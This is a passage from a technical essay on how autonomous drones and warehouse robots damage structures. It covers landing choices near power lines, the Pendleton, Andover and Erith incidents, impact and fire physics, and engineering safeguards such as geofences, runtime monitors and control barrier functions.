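The drone should land in the trees, even though it is certain to hit them, because the expected loss there is $4,000, compared with $16,000 on the grass. If the power line is missing from the map, the calculated loss for the grass falls to $1,000 and the drone lands there, although the true expected loss is still $16,000.

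The program can allow for gaps in its map. If a share $q$ of the grass strips that look clear have an unrecorded line above them, the expected loss from choosing one is $1,000 + 15,000q$ dollars. The trees are the better choice if $q$ is more than 20%.

The result also depends on how much the operator thinks an outage costs. If it puts the cost of contact with the line below $10,000, the drone will choose the grass even with the line on its map. For the Browns Plains outage, $10,000 works out to only $4 or $5 per customer per hour without power. An operator that counted only its own bills might use an even lower figure, since Energex charged Wing nothing.

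Map data has also helped in tests. In *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site*, Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model that handles both images and text on 200 sets of four possible landing sites, half from Potsdam and half from Nanjing. Each site had an aerial or satellite image and map data about nearby places, such as schools, petrol stations and power lines. An answer was correct if the model rated the best site suitable and the worst unsuitable, and false if it rated the best unsuitable or the worst suitable.

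| | Correct, Potsdam | Correct, Nanjing | False, Potsdam | False, Nanjing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With map data | 68% | 67% | 11% | 8% |
| Without map data | 40% | 44% | 28% | 27% |

Hua and colleagues removed all the map data at once, so the results do not show how much the power lines mattered. Even with the map, about one answer in ten was false, which is too many for a drone that lands without a person checking its choice. Hua and colleagues report that 5% of answers were false after they excluded 80 difficult cases, but those cases are 40% of the test. Such a model would be more useful before a flight, when a person has time to review its list of landing places.

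### The February 2025 test at Pendleton

Even with a correct map, a drone may have to avoid two things at once. On 21 February 2025, Amazon was testing the Safe Contingent Landing manoeuvre of an MK30 drone at Pendleton, Oregon. Its staff had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area. While the MK30 hovered there, an employee flew another drone above it to trigger the manoeuvre. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but hit the cart and came to a stop on the ground beside it. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate, and crashed.

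The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control and impact with the ground. The weather was clear with a light wind, and Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident. The NTSB did not say whether the drone failed to detect the cart or detected it and descended anyway, so its report does not establish an AI error. The NTSB also listed "Aircraft control - Pilot" among its findings, although it described no action by the remote pilot. Anyone who counts accidents by these categories could mistake this one for a piloting error.

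Hitting the cart might have been the right choice if the aircraft above had carried people and the drone had no time to move sideways. The second climb is harder to defend, because it took the drone back towards where the other aircraft had been.

It was also roughly the opposite of what happened at Pendleton two months earlier, when two MK30s cut power to their motors in mid-air. This drone had power when it should have stayed on the ground. Requiring more evidence of a landing before the motors may stop makes a mid-air shutdown less likely, but a drone on the ground is then more likely to keep its motors running. The NTSB doesn't explain the second climb, so it is unknown whether the landing detection was at fault.

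### Surveyed landing places and forbidden zones

The Utah Department of Transportation's *Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Guide* suggests designating emergency landing areas in advance, especially for medical, rural and disaster-response flights. Operators and emergency services can then check the obstacles, slopes and access at each area before it is needed.

The number of surveyed landing areas an operator needs depends on how far a faulty drone can fly. In a delivery zone with a radius of 7.5 miles, it would take more than 4,000 to have one within 185 m of every point. If the drone can still fly 2 km, the minimum is about 36, and somewhat more in practice because the circles around the areas have to overlap. Surveyed landing areas are therefore realistic for a cell tower outage or bad weather, when the drone may still be able to cruise, but a drone with a failing battery will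 often have to land on whatever is below it.

Operators can also mark power lines as forbidden, so they don't have to estimate the harm of an outage. Amazon says its planning software already draws routes around known power lines, but a clear route may not have a clear place to land at every point. The landing software needs the same map, with a forbidden strip on either side of each line.

A no-landing strip along a power line has to be wider than the sum of the drone's position error, half its width and any drift in the wind. Western Power Distribution, a UK electricity network operator, advised drone users to stay more than 50 m from overhead lines. In a suburb with lines along parallel streets 100 m apart, a 50 m strip on each side of every line would leave nowhere to land, while a 10 m strip would leave 80% of the ground available. The software also needs a rule for when the drone can't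 reach any permitted spot, and under that rule the drone should hit a power line rather than a crowd.

### Contacting the utility and retrieving the machine

Once a machine is on a power line, the operator needs to reach someone who can switch the line off. UDOT recommends that, before flights begin, communities establish who can isolate the power, and that they test these contacts before the first incident. Wing said it reported the Browns Plains landing to Energex immediately, so a missing contact was probably not the problem there. A prior agreement could also cover how to identify the exact section of line and whether the utility can supply most customers by another route while its crew works.

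The utility should decide who removes the machine. *Drone Safety*, from the US electricity company FirstEnergy, tells drone owners never to retrieve a drone from a power line themselves and to call the company instead. Wing sends its own staff to recover a drone after a contingency landing and asks the public not to touch it. Amazon also sends a recovery team, which works with residents and, when needed, local authorities, but Amazon's description of the process does not mention utilities. Removing the drone in Huntington Woods required cutting power to only one home, but on an 11,000-volt line the same precaution can affect thousands of customers.

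A drone that has landed under control can still be dangerous to the people retrieving it. UDOT warns that a damaged battery may hold energy and catch fire again after the flames are out. The motors may also restart, as the second climb at Pendleton showed. Before anyone approaches, the operator should lock the motors remotely and confirm to the utility that they are locked. The crew also needs a way to disconnect the battery if the radio link has failed.

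## What an impact does to a structure

A small machine can damage a large structure by hitting it, by conducting electricity across it or by setting it on fire. The machine's weight and speed limit the force of an impact, but they don't limit the damage from electricity or fire, which get most of their energy from the power line, the battery or the contents of the building. In 2019, a fire that began on the plastic lid of one robot destroyed a warehouse.

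### Energy and force

A machine of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has a kinetic energy of

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone weighs about 36 kg. At 20 m/s, roughly the average speed of the first drone on its way to the crane in Tolleson, its kinetic energy is 7.2 kJ. If its motors stop at 61 m (200 ft), the fall to the ground adds $mgh$, or about 21.5 kJ, ignoring air resistance. With air resistance and a terminal velocity of 34 m/s, a plausible guess for a drone of its size, the fall would add about 13.4 kJ.

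The table compares this with other machines. The masses of the robotaxi and the train are assumptions.

| Machine | Energy |
|---|---|
| 1.28 kg camera drone at 50 m/s | 1.6 kJ |
| 36 kg delivery drone at 20 m/s | 7.2 kJ |
| 2,200 kg robotaxi at 8 mph | 14 kJ |
| 36 kg delivery drone after falling 61 m without drag | 21.5 kJ |
| 30,000-tonne ore train at 1 m/s | 15,000 kJ |

The average force on the structure is the machine's kinetic energy divided by the distance over which it stops. A drone with 7.2 kJ of kinetic energy that crumples over 10 cm exerts an average force of 72 kN, the weight of just over seven tonnes. If the structure also deforms and the stopping distance grows to 50 cm, the force drops to 14.4 kN. A crane boom is stiff and strong, so nearly all the crumpling happens in the drone. The crane in Tolleson had only paint marks.

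The damage from an impact depends on what the object is made of as well as its kinetic energy. AOPA's *Drone collisions with aircraft modeled* describes computer models in which a drone damaged an aircraft more than a bird of the same weight and kinetic energy did. A bird's flesh behaves more like a fluid in a fast impact, whereas a drone has metal parts. In the worst simulated cases, the drone went through the skin of the tail and damaged the structure underneath. *Team Studies Drone Strikes on Airplanes* describes physical tests at the German research institute Fraunhofer EMI, in which a drone's battery and motor made deep dents in aluminium plates and were themselves destroyed.

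In the impact tests that McNeill (2025) modelled, drones flying at high speed went through thin plates. A simple model that treated the drone's components as blunt, rigid objects predicted the peak load to within 15%, so engineers may not need a full simulation to estimate the load on a panel.

### Roofs, glass and cables

*AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), says that drones under 25 kg generally cannot penetrate buildings unless they fly at unusual speeds or the building material is weak, as in tents and glass roofs. The operator of a heavier drone needs evidence, such as tests, simulations or operating experience, to count buildings as shelter for the people inside.

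The energy threshold is convenient but crude, because a 25 kg drone at 24 m/s and a 36 kg drone at 20 m/s both have 7.2 kJ. The area of contact matters too. A plywood roof that could absorb 13.5 kJ per square metre of contact would stop a drone with 7.2 kJ only if at least 0.53 m² of the drone hit the roof at once. A drone with 21.5 kJ would need 1.6 m². A drone that lands on one arm has a far smaller contact area. However, this calculation overstates the danger because it ignores the energy that the drone absorbs as it breaks.

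A drone fell on a garage roof in Huntington Woods and damaged it, but no hole through the roof was reported. The height from which the drone fell is not public. A free fall of 5 m would have given it about 1.8 kJ of energy, a twelfth of the energy from a 61 m fall. The light damage is therefore weak evidence of what a fall from cruising height would do.

Published impact tests mostly use much smaller drones. Virginia Tech's *To fly drones over roads safely* (2021) describes a test that used a pneumatic sled to drive a Mavic, a small camera drone, into a car windscreen. Between 25 and 62.5 mph, the impacts left only streaks of rubber and plastic, because the drone slid up the sloping glass. The researchers had expected the damage to increase steadily with speed. Even if the Mavic weighed a full kilogram, its kinetic energy at 62.5 mph would be about 390 J, less than a fifteenth of the delivery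 drone's 7.2 kJ.

In *Preliminary Damage Severity Evaluation of Ground Vehicles and Covered Walkways*, Che Man, Hu and colleagues simulated a 1.28 kg drone hitting cars and covered walkways. At up to 50 m/s, the drone dented a steel car roof and a walkway's aluminium panel but did not pierce them. Windscreens cracked, and in the most severe case the driver would have lost almost all visibility. The paper's results describe the drone's camera penetrating the windscreen in that case, but its conclusion reports no penetration. They had checked their windscreen model only against tests with a dummy head at up to 11.2 m/s. They recommend further work on heavier drones, and their results cannot show whether a walkway would stop a 36 kg drone.

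There is even less relevant evidence on building glass. The physical tests on glass plates that Che Man and colleagues cite used impacts at 12.7 m/s, well below a delivery drone's cruising speed.

No published test of a drone hitting an overhead cable has come to light, but simple mechanics explains why a cable can fail under a modest push. If a drone pushes sideways with force $F$ at the middle of a taut cable of length $L$ and moves it by $\delta$, the tension in the cable is

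$$T = \frac{FL}{4\delta}$$

If a push moves a 30 m span of cable by half a metre, the tension in the cable is 15 times the push. A drone that pushes with 100 N, less than a third of its own weight, would put 1,500 N on the cable and on the bracket that holds it to the house. The tension is lower in a sagging cable, because it moves further before it tightens. A propeller can also cut the cable. Public accounts of the severed internet cable in Waco do not establish whether it snapped or the propeller cut it.

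### When a machine touches a power line

Current flows only if it has a path between two points at different voltages. A drone that touches only one wire, like a bird sitting on it, therefore carries almost no current. The drone becomes dangerous when it connects two wires, or one wire and an earthed part of the pole. It does not have to touch both, because 11,000 volts can jump a centimetre or two of air.

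If the drone has a carbon-fibre or metal frame, the connection has little resistance and thousands of amps may flow. The line's protective equipment should detect this and cut the power within a fraction of a second. Many lines have a switch that restores power automatically after a short pause. If the drone has fallen clear by then, customers may see only a flicker. If it is still there, the switch cuts the power again, and after a few attempts it leaves the power off until a crew arrives.

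A plastic or foam body behaves differently. It barely conducts when clean and dry, but moisture and dirt can start tracking, the creeping surface current that Energex reported at Browns Plains. The heating power is

$$P = \frac{V^2}{R}$$

where $V$ is the voltage across the body and $R$ its resistance. On an 11,000-volt line, the voltage between one wire and the earth is about 6,350 volts. With a resistance of one million ohms, the surface heats up with 40 watts, like a small light bulb. If that chars the plastic, the charred track conducts better. By the time the resistance has fallen to 10,000 ohms, the power is 4 kilowatts, enough to start a fire.

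The current at that point is still only about 0.6 amps, less than a kettle draws, so protective equipment that responds to large currents may not react. A drone can therefore rest on a line for some time without causing an outage before it catches fire. There appear to be no published tests of delivery drones on live lines, so the Browns Plains landing is the most direct evidence available.

### How a damaged battery catches fire

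A lithium-ion cell keeps its two electrodes apart with a plastic film that is typically a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. If an impact crushes or pierces the cell, the electrodes can touch, and the stored energy turns into heat at that spot. Above a certain temperature, the materials in the cell start to react with one another and release more heat. The cell keeps getting hotter as long as

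$$Q(T) > k\,(T - T_0)$$

where $Q(T)$ is the heat the reactions produce each second at temperature $T$, $T_0$ is the temperature of the surroundings, and $k$ measures how easily heat escapes. Heat loss grows in proportion to the temperature difference, but heat production grows much faster. Once it is ahead, the process is hard to stop, and engineers call it thermal runaway. The cell vents flammable gas and can heat its neighbours until they do the same.

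A battery holds far more energy than the impact that damages it. The battery Fraunhofer tested weighed about 700 g and, at a typical 200 watt-hours per kilogram, would hold about 500 kJ when full. That is 70 times the kinetic energy of a 36 kg drone at 20 m/s. A delivery drone needs a larger battery.

However, a crash is far from certain to ignite the battery. A researcher quoted by AOPA called the absence of explosions in the collision work "a nice surprise". One battery burned after the two crashes in Tolleson, while the wreckage of the drone that hit an apartment building in Richardson smoked but did not start a fire. A damaged cell may take minutes or hours to heat up, so a battery that does not burn on impact may still catch fire later. A burning battery can set fire to a house if the drone comes to rest on a shingle roof, but it may do no damage on bare ground.

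### Andover, 2019: a fault in a charging unit

Ocado is a British online grocer that also sells warehouse technology to other retailers. Its warehouse in Andover, southern England, stored groceries in two dense blocks, known as grids, each about 120 m long, 80 m wide and 6 m high. Robots drove across the top and lifted goods out. No aisles separated the stock, and people could not get inside the grids.

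Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) gives this sequence of events for the morning of 5 February 2019, based partly on Ocado's camera footage. The time of the emergency call is approximate.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:41 | Arcing, an electric discharge through the air, starts a fire while a robot is charging |
| 02:15 | An engineer sees the fire, which the air-sampling detection system has missed |
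| 02:26 | The sprinklers start |
| After 02:26 | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again |
| about 02:45 | Staff call the fire service |

Euronews (2019) reported that, according to Ocado, an electrical fault in a first-generation charging unit at the edge of the grid had set fire to a robot's plastic lid. The fire authority also traced the ignition to charging. This was an electrical fault and not an AI error, because the robot was not making a navigation decision that could have caused the fire and neither account describes a software fault.

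Ocado at first believed the fire was contained, but Ocado Group's *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019) reports that it spread the following night and brought down part of the roof. BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* (2019) reports that more than 300 firefighters were at work at the height of the fire, and that about 100 residents had to leave their homes because a three-tonne cylinder of ammonia might explode. Four firefighters needed treatment for minor smoke inhalation. Crews tried foam, hoses and a high-pressure lance over four days, but the fire was deep inside a grid they could not enter, and the building was a total loss.

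The fire authority concluded that the hour's delay had made early intervention impossible and that the fire grew significantly while the sprinklers were off. BAFSA, a trade body for the sprinkler industry, argued that the sprinklers could have kept the fire small for many hours if staff had left them on.

BAFSA has a vested interest in that conclusion, and the timing gives some reason to doubt it. The fire had burned for 45 minutes when the sprinklers started, so it may have been too deep in the grid for water from above to control. But the insurer had designed the sprinklers to hold a fire until the fire service arrived, and turning them off removed the only automatic protection still working. The evidence shows that the shut-off made matters worse, but not that the building would otherwise have survived.

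A second report, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), concluded that firefighters could not have saved the building, given how far the fire had developed. The fire service was judging its own work, but the conclusion is plausible. The two reports give different numbers of robots, over 500 in the first and over 1,000 in the second.

### Erith, 2021: a collision of three robots

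On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid of Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. About 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that 15 fire engines and about 100 firefighters attended, and that the fire was "deep seated". Crews had it under control at 02:17 the next morning, more than 13 hours after the call at 12:42.

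The sprinklers worked, and the fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, according to Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021). Two days after the fire, vans were again delivering from the site with orders packed elsewhere, and within a week the site was filling orders itself.

Ocado has not explained why the robots collided or how the collision led to a fire. A route-planning error, a wrong position, an outdated command or a jammed wheel could each cause a collision. The brigade's page still lists the cause as under investigation, so the collision remains the company's own account. There is no published evidence that an AI error caused it.

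### Why the losses were so different

Both fires began with a fault in a few machines at most, and the one that destroyed a building started on a single robot.

| | Andover | Erith |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fault | Arcing while a robot charged | Collision of three robots |
| Call to the fire service | About an hour after ignition | 12:42, time of ignition not published |
| Sprinklers | Off for five minutes | Worked, with no reported shut-off |
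| Physical damage | Whole building | Under 1% of the grid |
| Reported cost | About £100 million | About £35 million in lost revenue |

The most likely reason is how long each fire burned before anyone noticed it. The Andover fire began in the middle of the night and burned for 34 minutes before anyone saw it. The Erith fire broke out in the middle of the day, with hundreds of people in the building who may have noticed it quickly. Fire engineers often assume that the heat from a growing fire increases with the square of its age. On that assumption, a fire with enough fuel and air releases 81 times as much heat after 45 minutes as after five. The grid in Andover had plenty of fuel.

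After the Andover fire, Ocado also removed the plastic lids from its robots and added heat sensors and local smoke detectors, according to BBC News. The company credits its protective measures for the limited damage in Erith and says that it introduced many of them after a safety review in 2019. That claim is reasonable, because the changes addressed the late detection at Andover and removed the plastic that had fuelled the first flames. But two fires are too few to separate the effect of the new equipment from the effects of the time of day and the exact place where each fire began. The Erith fire still took 100 firefighters half a day to control.

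### Damage that outlasts the repair

The fire in Erith damaged less than 1% of the grid, but Ocado Group estimated that it lost about 300,000 orders. Revenue fell by 19% in the remaining seven weeks of the quarter. City AM's *Hot under the collar* reported a forecast operating loss of about £10 million from the incident. The Independent's *Major fire breaks out at Ocado warehouse after three robots collide* reported that some affected customers lived as far away as Winchester, and that some were isolating with Covid and relied on the deliveries.

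Before the fire, Ocado's Andover warehouse handled more than 30,000 orders a week, a tenth of the company's capacity. It reopened in 2021, and two years of lost orders at that rate would amount to about three million, although other warehouses took on some of the work. BBC News' *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* (2019) reported that Ocado put the cost of the fire at £100 million and planned to cut 400 jobs. Ocado Group's *Full Year Results 2021* includes £78.6 million of insurance income from the fire, so insurers bore much of the loss.

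Customer-hours without supply are a simple measure of lost service for electricity and internet lines. The Wing drone's landing in Browns Plains caused at least 2,200 customer-hours without electricity. If a severed household internet cable takes a day to repair, more than 90 would have to be cut to match that, counting an hour without internet the same as an hour without electricity. Ranking by repair bill alone would put the severed cable in Waco above the Browns Plains landing, because Amazon paid to repair the cable, while the network operator did not charge Wing.

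Rare events can dominate the total cost of impacts even if nearly all impacts are trivial. Suppose an ordinary scrape costs £2,000 and a major fire costs £100 million. If one scrape in 50,000 leads to such a fire, fires add £2,000 to the average cost of a scrape, doubling it to £4,000. An operator would then save more by stopping three-quarters of those fires from spreading (£1,500 per scrape on average) than by preventing a quarter of its scrapes (£1,000).

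An operator is unlikely to learn from experience in time that major fires account for half the average cost of a scrape. If one scrape in 50,000 causes a major fire, the operator has about a 90% chance of getting through its first 5,000 scrapes without one. It would then calculate an average cost of £2,000 from its records, instead of £4,000.

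## Engineering limits that keep an error away from the structure

An AI error does no damage if the machine stops or turns away before it hits anything. Engineers can ensure this by adding distance, lowering speed, or using a simple program that overrides the AI. These measures work even when the AI is wrong, but nearly all of them need accurate positions for the machine and the structure.

### How much distance a machine needs

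The earlier calculation of how soon a drone must detect a cable covered reaction, braking and a fixed safety margin. To find the separation distance a machine needs, engineers can replace that margin with allowances for position error and wind:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e + w$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the reaction time, $a$ the deceleration, $e$ the position error and $w$ the distance a gust can push the machine. At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s², the first two terms are 4.5 m and 22.5 m, for a total of 27 m.

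*How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), guidance from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, allows 3 m for satellite position error, 3 m for imprecise position-holding and 1 m for map error. It adds an assumed 2 m for gusts.

| Speed | Reaction | Braking | Position error and wind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 4.5 m | 22.5 m | 9 m | 36 m |
| 7.5 m/s | 2.3 m | 5.6 m | 9 m | 16.9 m |
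| 3 m/s | 0.9 m | 0.9 m | 9 m | 10.8 m |

Halving the speed from 15 m/s reduces the first two terms from 27 m to 7.9 m, because the braking distance falls to a quarter. The total falls by only a little more than half. In a slow climb from a backyard, position error and wind make up most of the total, so slowing down further barely helps. A sensor that directly measures the gap to a cable helps more, because the satellite and map errors no longer matter.

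FOCA uses a similar calculation to set the width of the buffer around a planned flight area. It assumes that the pilot takes one second to react and that a multicopter brakes by tilting. A multicopter flying at 15 m/s needs a buffer of about 34 m if it tilts 45 degrees, the maximum, and 42 m if it tilts 30 degrees. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air and has to turn, which increases the buffer to about 62 m. Operators can skip the calculation and use the distance flown in ten seconds at cruise speed, which is 150 m at 15 m/s.

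### Geofences

A geofence makes a drone react when its measured position crosses a stored boundary. The boundary has to be some distance from a building, because the drone needs room to stop. FOCA therefore surrounds the planned flight area with a buffer in which the drone stops or turns back. Around the buffer is a strip of ground where the drone can come down if it fails to do either.

The width of the outer strip depends on how the flight ends. If the drone descends by parachute, it travels

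$$vt + v_w\frac{H}{v_z}$$

where $t$ is now the time until the parachute opens, $v_w$ the wind speed, $H$ the height and $v_z$ the rate of descent. From 60 m up at 15 m/s, with one second to open, a wind of 8 m/s and a descent at 5 m/s, that is 111 m. If the motors simply stop, the drone travels about 52 m, ignoring air resistance. A 36 kg drone would land with about 1.6 kJ under the parachute, compared with 25 kJ in the free fall. The parachute makes the impact much gentler but doubles the distance at which the drone might hit something.

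FOCA requires that a drone leave its permitted volume less than once in 10,000 flight hours where an escape would be especially dangerous, such as near a large crowd. It assumes that an off-the-shelf drone fails once in 100 hours. If every failure would otherwise carry the drone out of that volume, the containment has to work 99 times in 100. A geofence that runs on the autopilot may fail along with it, so FOCA suggests a strong tether or a separate system that can end the flight. The tether has the fewest ways to fail of the measures here, because it works without software or information about the drone's position.

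Ending the flight protects whatever lies beyond the outer strip, but a power line inside the strip is still at risk, so operators need to check the strip for structures as well as people.

Amazon applies a similar idea to a drone that has to dodge another aircraft. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) confine the manoeuvre to a tube around the planned route, at most a few tens of metres across, partly so that the drone does not swerve into something on the ground. This works only if the tube is clear. The crane in Tolleson stood on the planned route, so it would have been inside the tube.

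### A simple controller that can overrule the AI

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks the AI's commands during operation and can override them. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a high-performance one when safety is threatened, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it. It works in four steps:

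1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the command would take the machine.
3. If the machine would stay within a safe region, the monitor passes the command on.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over, for example by braking, until the machine is well inside the region again.

The safe region must contain only states from which the simple controller can still avoid the structure. A drone flying at 15 m/s toward a wall 20 m away is already outside the region if it needs 27 m to stop. Engineers can verify the simple controller thoroughly because it has only one job. They do not have to verify the AI to the same standard, which is the main attraction of the design.

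The region is difficult to draw. If engineers calculate it in advance for all conditions, it has to be small, so the monitor interrupts the AI too often. Calculating it during operation leaves the AI more freedom but may overload a small computer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a method that does most of the calculation in advance and then adjusts the region to current conditions. In three test runs, the machine stayed within 1 m of its path, and the backup controller took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. These runs show that the method can work, but three are too few to reliably estimate how often it would fail.

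The monitor also has to keep running when the AI's computer freezes. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) propose putting the monitor on separate hardware between the planner and the flight controls. It would trigger a landing if the satellite position became too imprecise, and a return to base if the radio link failed.

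In the proposed design, the monitor should act within 100 milliseconds of a fault. But in the example given, the design's formula shows a six-motor drone with a damaged motor reaching the largest recoverable tilt in about 93 milliseconds. The design has not yet been built or flown, so the target can still be corrected.

### Control barrier functions

Switching between controllers can be abrupt. A control barrier function lets the monitor change the AI's command only as much as necessary. It is a function $h$ of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The monitor permits a command only if

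$$\dot{h} + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ would change and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that engineers choose. Let $h$ be a drone's distance from a boundary around a wall, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. The drone may approach at up to 10 m/s when it is 10 m away, but at only 2 m/s when it is 2 m away. At the boundary it may not approach at all.

A drone's motors change its speed only gradually, so the inequality has to include acceleration. Engineers do this by applying the same rule a second time, as Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, shows. With the same constant both times, the result is

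$$\ddot{h} + 2\alpha\dot{h} + \alpha^2 h \ge 0$$

A drone flying straight at the wall at speed $v$ must therefore brake at $2\alpha v - \alpha^2 h$ or more. The table shows the result 10 m from the boundary for a drone that can brake at up to 5 m/s².

| Speed | Minimum braking | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | −2 m/s² | Lets the drone accelerate by up to 2 m/s² |
| 6 m/s | 2 m/s² | Makes the drone brake at 2 m/s² or more |
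| 8 m/s | 6 m/s² | Finds no permitted command |

The drone in the last row could still stop in 6.4 m, but the inequality requires harder braking than the drone can manage. This can happen if perception detects the wall only at 10 m. If the wall had been detected at 16 m or farther, the monitor would have started to slow the drone at 16 m and avoided the problem. The software therefore needs a fallback for late detection, and full braking would work here.

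Rahmadiansah tested the method in a simulation with one or three round obstacles. Without the monitor, the drone followed its planned path closely and went up to 1.6 m inside the boundary around an obstacle. With the monitor, it stayed outside the boundary, but its typical distance from the planned path rose from 5 cm to 91 cm in the one-obstacle course. When he limited acceleration to 0.5 m/s² in the three-obstacle course, the monitor found no permitted command at 352 time steps and the drone went 1.4 m inside the boundary. Raising the limit to 0.75 m/s² was enough to prevent this.

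The simulated drone was given the obstacles' exact positions and passed within a millimetre of the boundary. The boundary included a safety margin of 45 cm, while FOCA allows 7 m for position errors. A real drone that relied on satellite positioning would need a much larger margin.

Liu, İdikut and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions*, used a more complete model that includes the drone's tilt and rotation. On 300 simulated courses with 12 to 28 obstacles, the drone never collided. It reached its goal on 261 of them and got stuck at the edge of an obstacle on the other 39. A real drone that got stuck would eventually have to land with a low battery, possibly on something fragile. Liu and colleagues also made three real flights among nine obstacles without a collision. External cameras tracked the drone, and the software had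 the obstacles' positions in advance, so the flights did not test whether the drone could find a structure by itself.

The largest machine to have flown with such a monitor is probably the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. Their monitor blends the pilot's command $k_d$ with a backup manoeuvre $k_b$, a level turn away from the boundary:

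$$k = (1-\lambda)\,k_d + \lambda\,k_b$$

The weight $\lambda$ is close to 0 far from the limit and rises to 1 at the limit. Pilots tried to cross a geofence, an altitude floor and a ceiling, and the monitor stopped them every time. But the jet slightly exceeded its g-force limit, because the monitor used a simplified model of how quickly the aircraft responds. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

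These are the most convincing results for a large machine, although Singletary runs a company that develops this technology. The monitor supervised a human pilot, not an AI. This difference matters less because the monitor applies the same rule to any command, but an AI could change its commands faster than a pilot can. The boundaries were also virtual, so a small position error would not have damaged anything.

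### When the monitor shares the error

A monitor can guarantee only that the machine stays away from the structure's position in the monitor's data. If it uses the planner's obstacle record and a crane is missing from that record, it will approve a route through the crane. A monitor that relied on the same lidar as the drones at Pendleton could have wrongly confirmed that they had landed. In both cases, the machine would crash even though the monitor had calculated correctly from its data.

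Running two identical copies of the monitor doesn't protect against a software fault, because both copies contain it. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system for automating engineering and operations, notes that such shared faults are the main concern about common-cause failure in the digital controls of nuclear plants. The established defence is to use different designs.

Giacomossi and colleagues assume two independent navigation channels that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their target is at most one joint failure in 10 million hours. By the formula for common-cause failure given earlier, the channels miss that target if more than about 0.09% of failures have a shared cause.

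A monitor can also check the wrong quantity. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on position or tilt do not limit how fast a drone's motors and body rotate. A drone well inside its geofence may already be losing control because its controller keeps overcorrecting.

One monitoring method uses motor speeds to detect when a drone is approaching instability. As it does, the drone takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so each reading resembles the previous one more closely. On real flight data from four drones, with 91 losses of control, the method gave up to 0.9 seconds of warning. At 15 m/s, a drone covers 13.5 m in that time, half the distance it needs to react and brake, so the warning may be enough to correct the controller but not to stop the drone.

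### What a second sensor buys and costs

A second sensor for obstacles should work differently from the first, as the lidar and barometer do for height. Callari and colleagues note that cameras measure direction well but distance poorly. Radar is usually better at distance than at direction, so the two together can place an object more precisely than either could alone. Radar also works in darkness and glare, and a camera may detect a fibre-optic cable that reflects too little of the signal for radar to detect.

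The benefit depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of cables and raises a false alarm on 18% of climbs (the figure calculated earlier), and that the errors are independent.

| Rule | Cables missed | Climbs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 18% |
| Stop if either of two detects a cable | 1% | 33% |
| Stop only if both detect one | 19% | 3% |
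| Stop if two of three detect one | 3% | 9% |

Adding a second sensor can make a drone more likely to hit a cable if the software waits for both sensors to agree, because the drone won't stop if either one misses the cable. A drone in a slow climb can usually stop whenever either sensor detects something, since a pause uses only a little battery. A robotaxi in traffic risks a rear-end collision each time it brakes, so a third sensor may be worth its price to reduce unnecessary braking.

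Extra weight matters most on small drones. The power needed to hover rises roughly with the mass to the power of 1.5. Adding 500 g of equipment to a 36 kg delivery drone would increase the power needed by about 2%, but adding 200 g to a 1.3 kg camera drone would increase it by 24%.

### AI that controls fixed plant

AI can also damage equipment that never moves, by choosing the wrong settings for pumps, cooling or power equipment. A pump that runs against a closed valve overheats, and so does a motor that starts too often. If a valve closes suddenly, the moving water causes a pressure surge of

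$$\Delta p = \rho c\,\Delta v$$

where $\rho$ is the water's density, $c$ the speed of the pressure wave and $\Delta v$ the change in flow speed. In a steel pipe, with $c$ at about 1,200 m/s, stopping water that flows at 2 m/s adds 24 bar. Many pipes have a rating of only 10 or 16 bar.

Engineers can prevent this with limits on each setting, on how fast it may change and on how often a machine may start. The limits need a margin for the same reasons that a drone needs separation distance. Suppose servers start to fail at 35 °C, the room warms by 1 °C a minute when cooling is inadequate, and the backup takes four minutes to restore adequate cooling. If the thermometer could read 1 °C too low, the AI has to keep the room at 30 °C or below.

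Google's data-centre cooling system is a well-known example. At first, its AI only made recommendations, which staff carried out. In 2018, Google and the AI company DeepMind announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible settings would affect energy use, and the system chose those predicted to use the least energy within safety limits. It discarded low-confidence choices. The data centre's local control system then checked the remaining instructions against its own limits before carrying them out. Staff could switch the AI off at any time, and conventional rules would then control the cooling.

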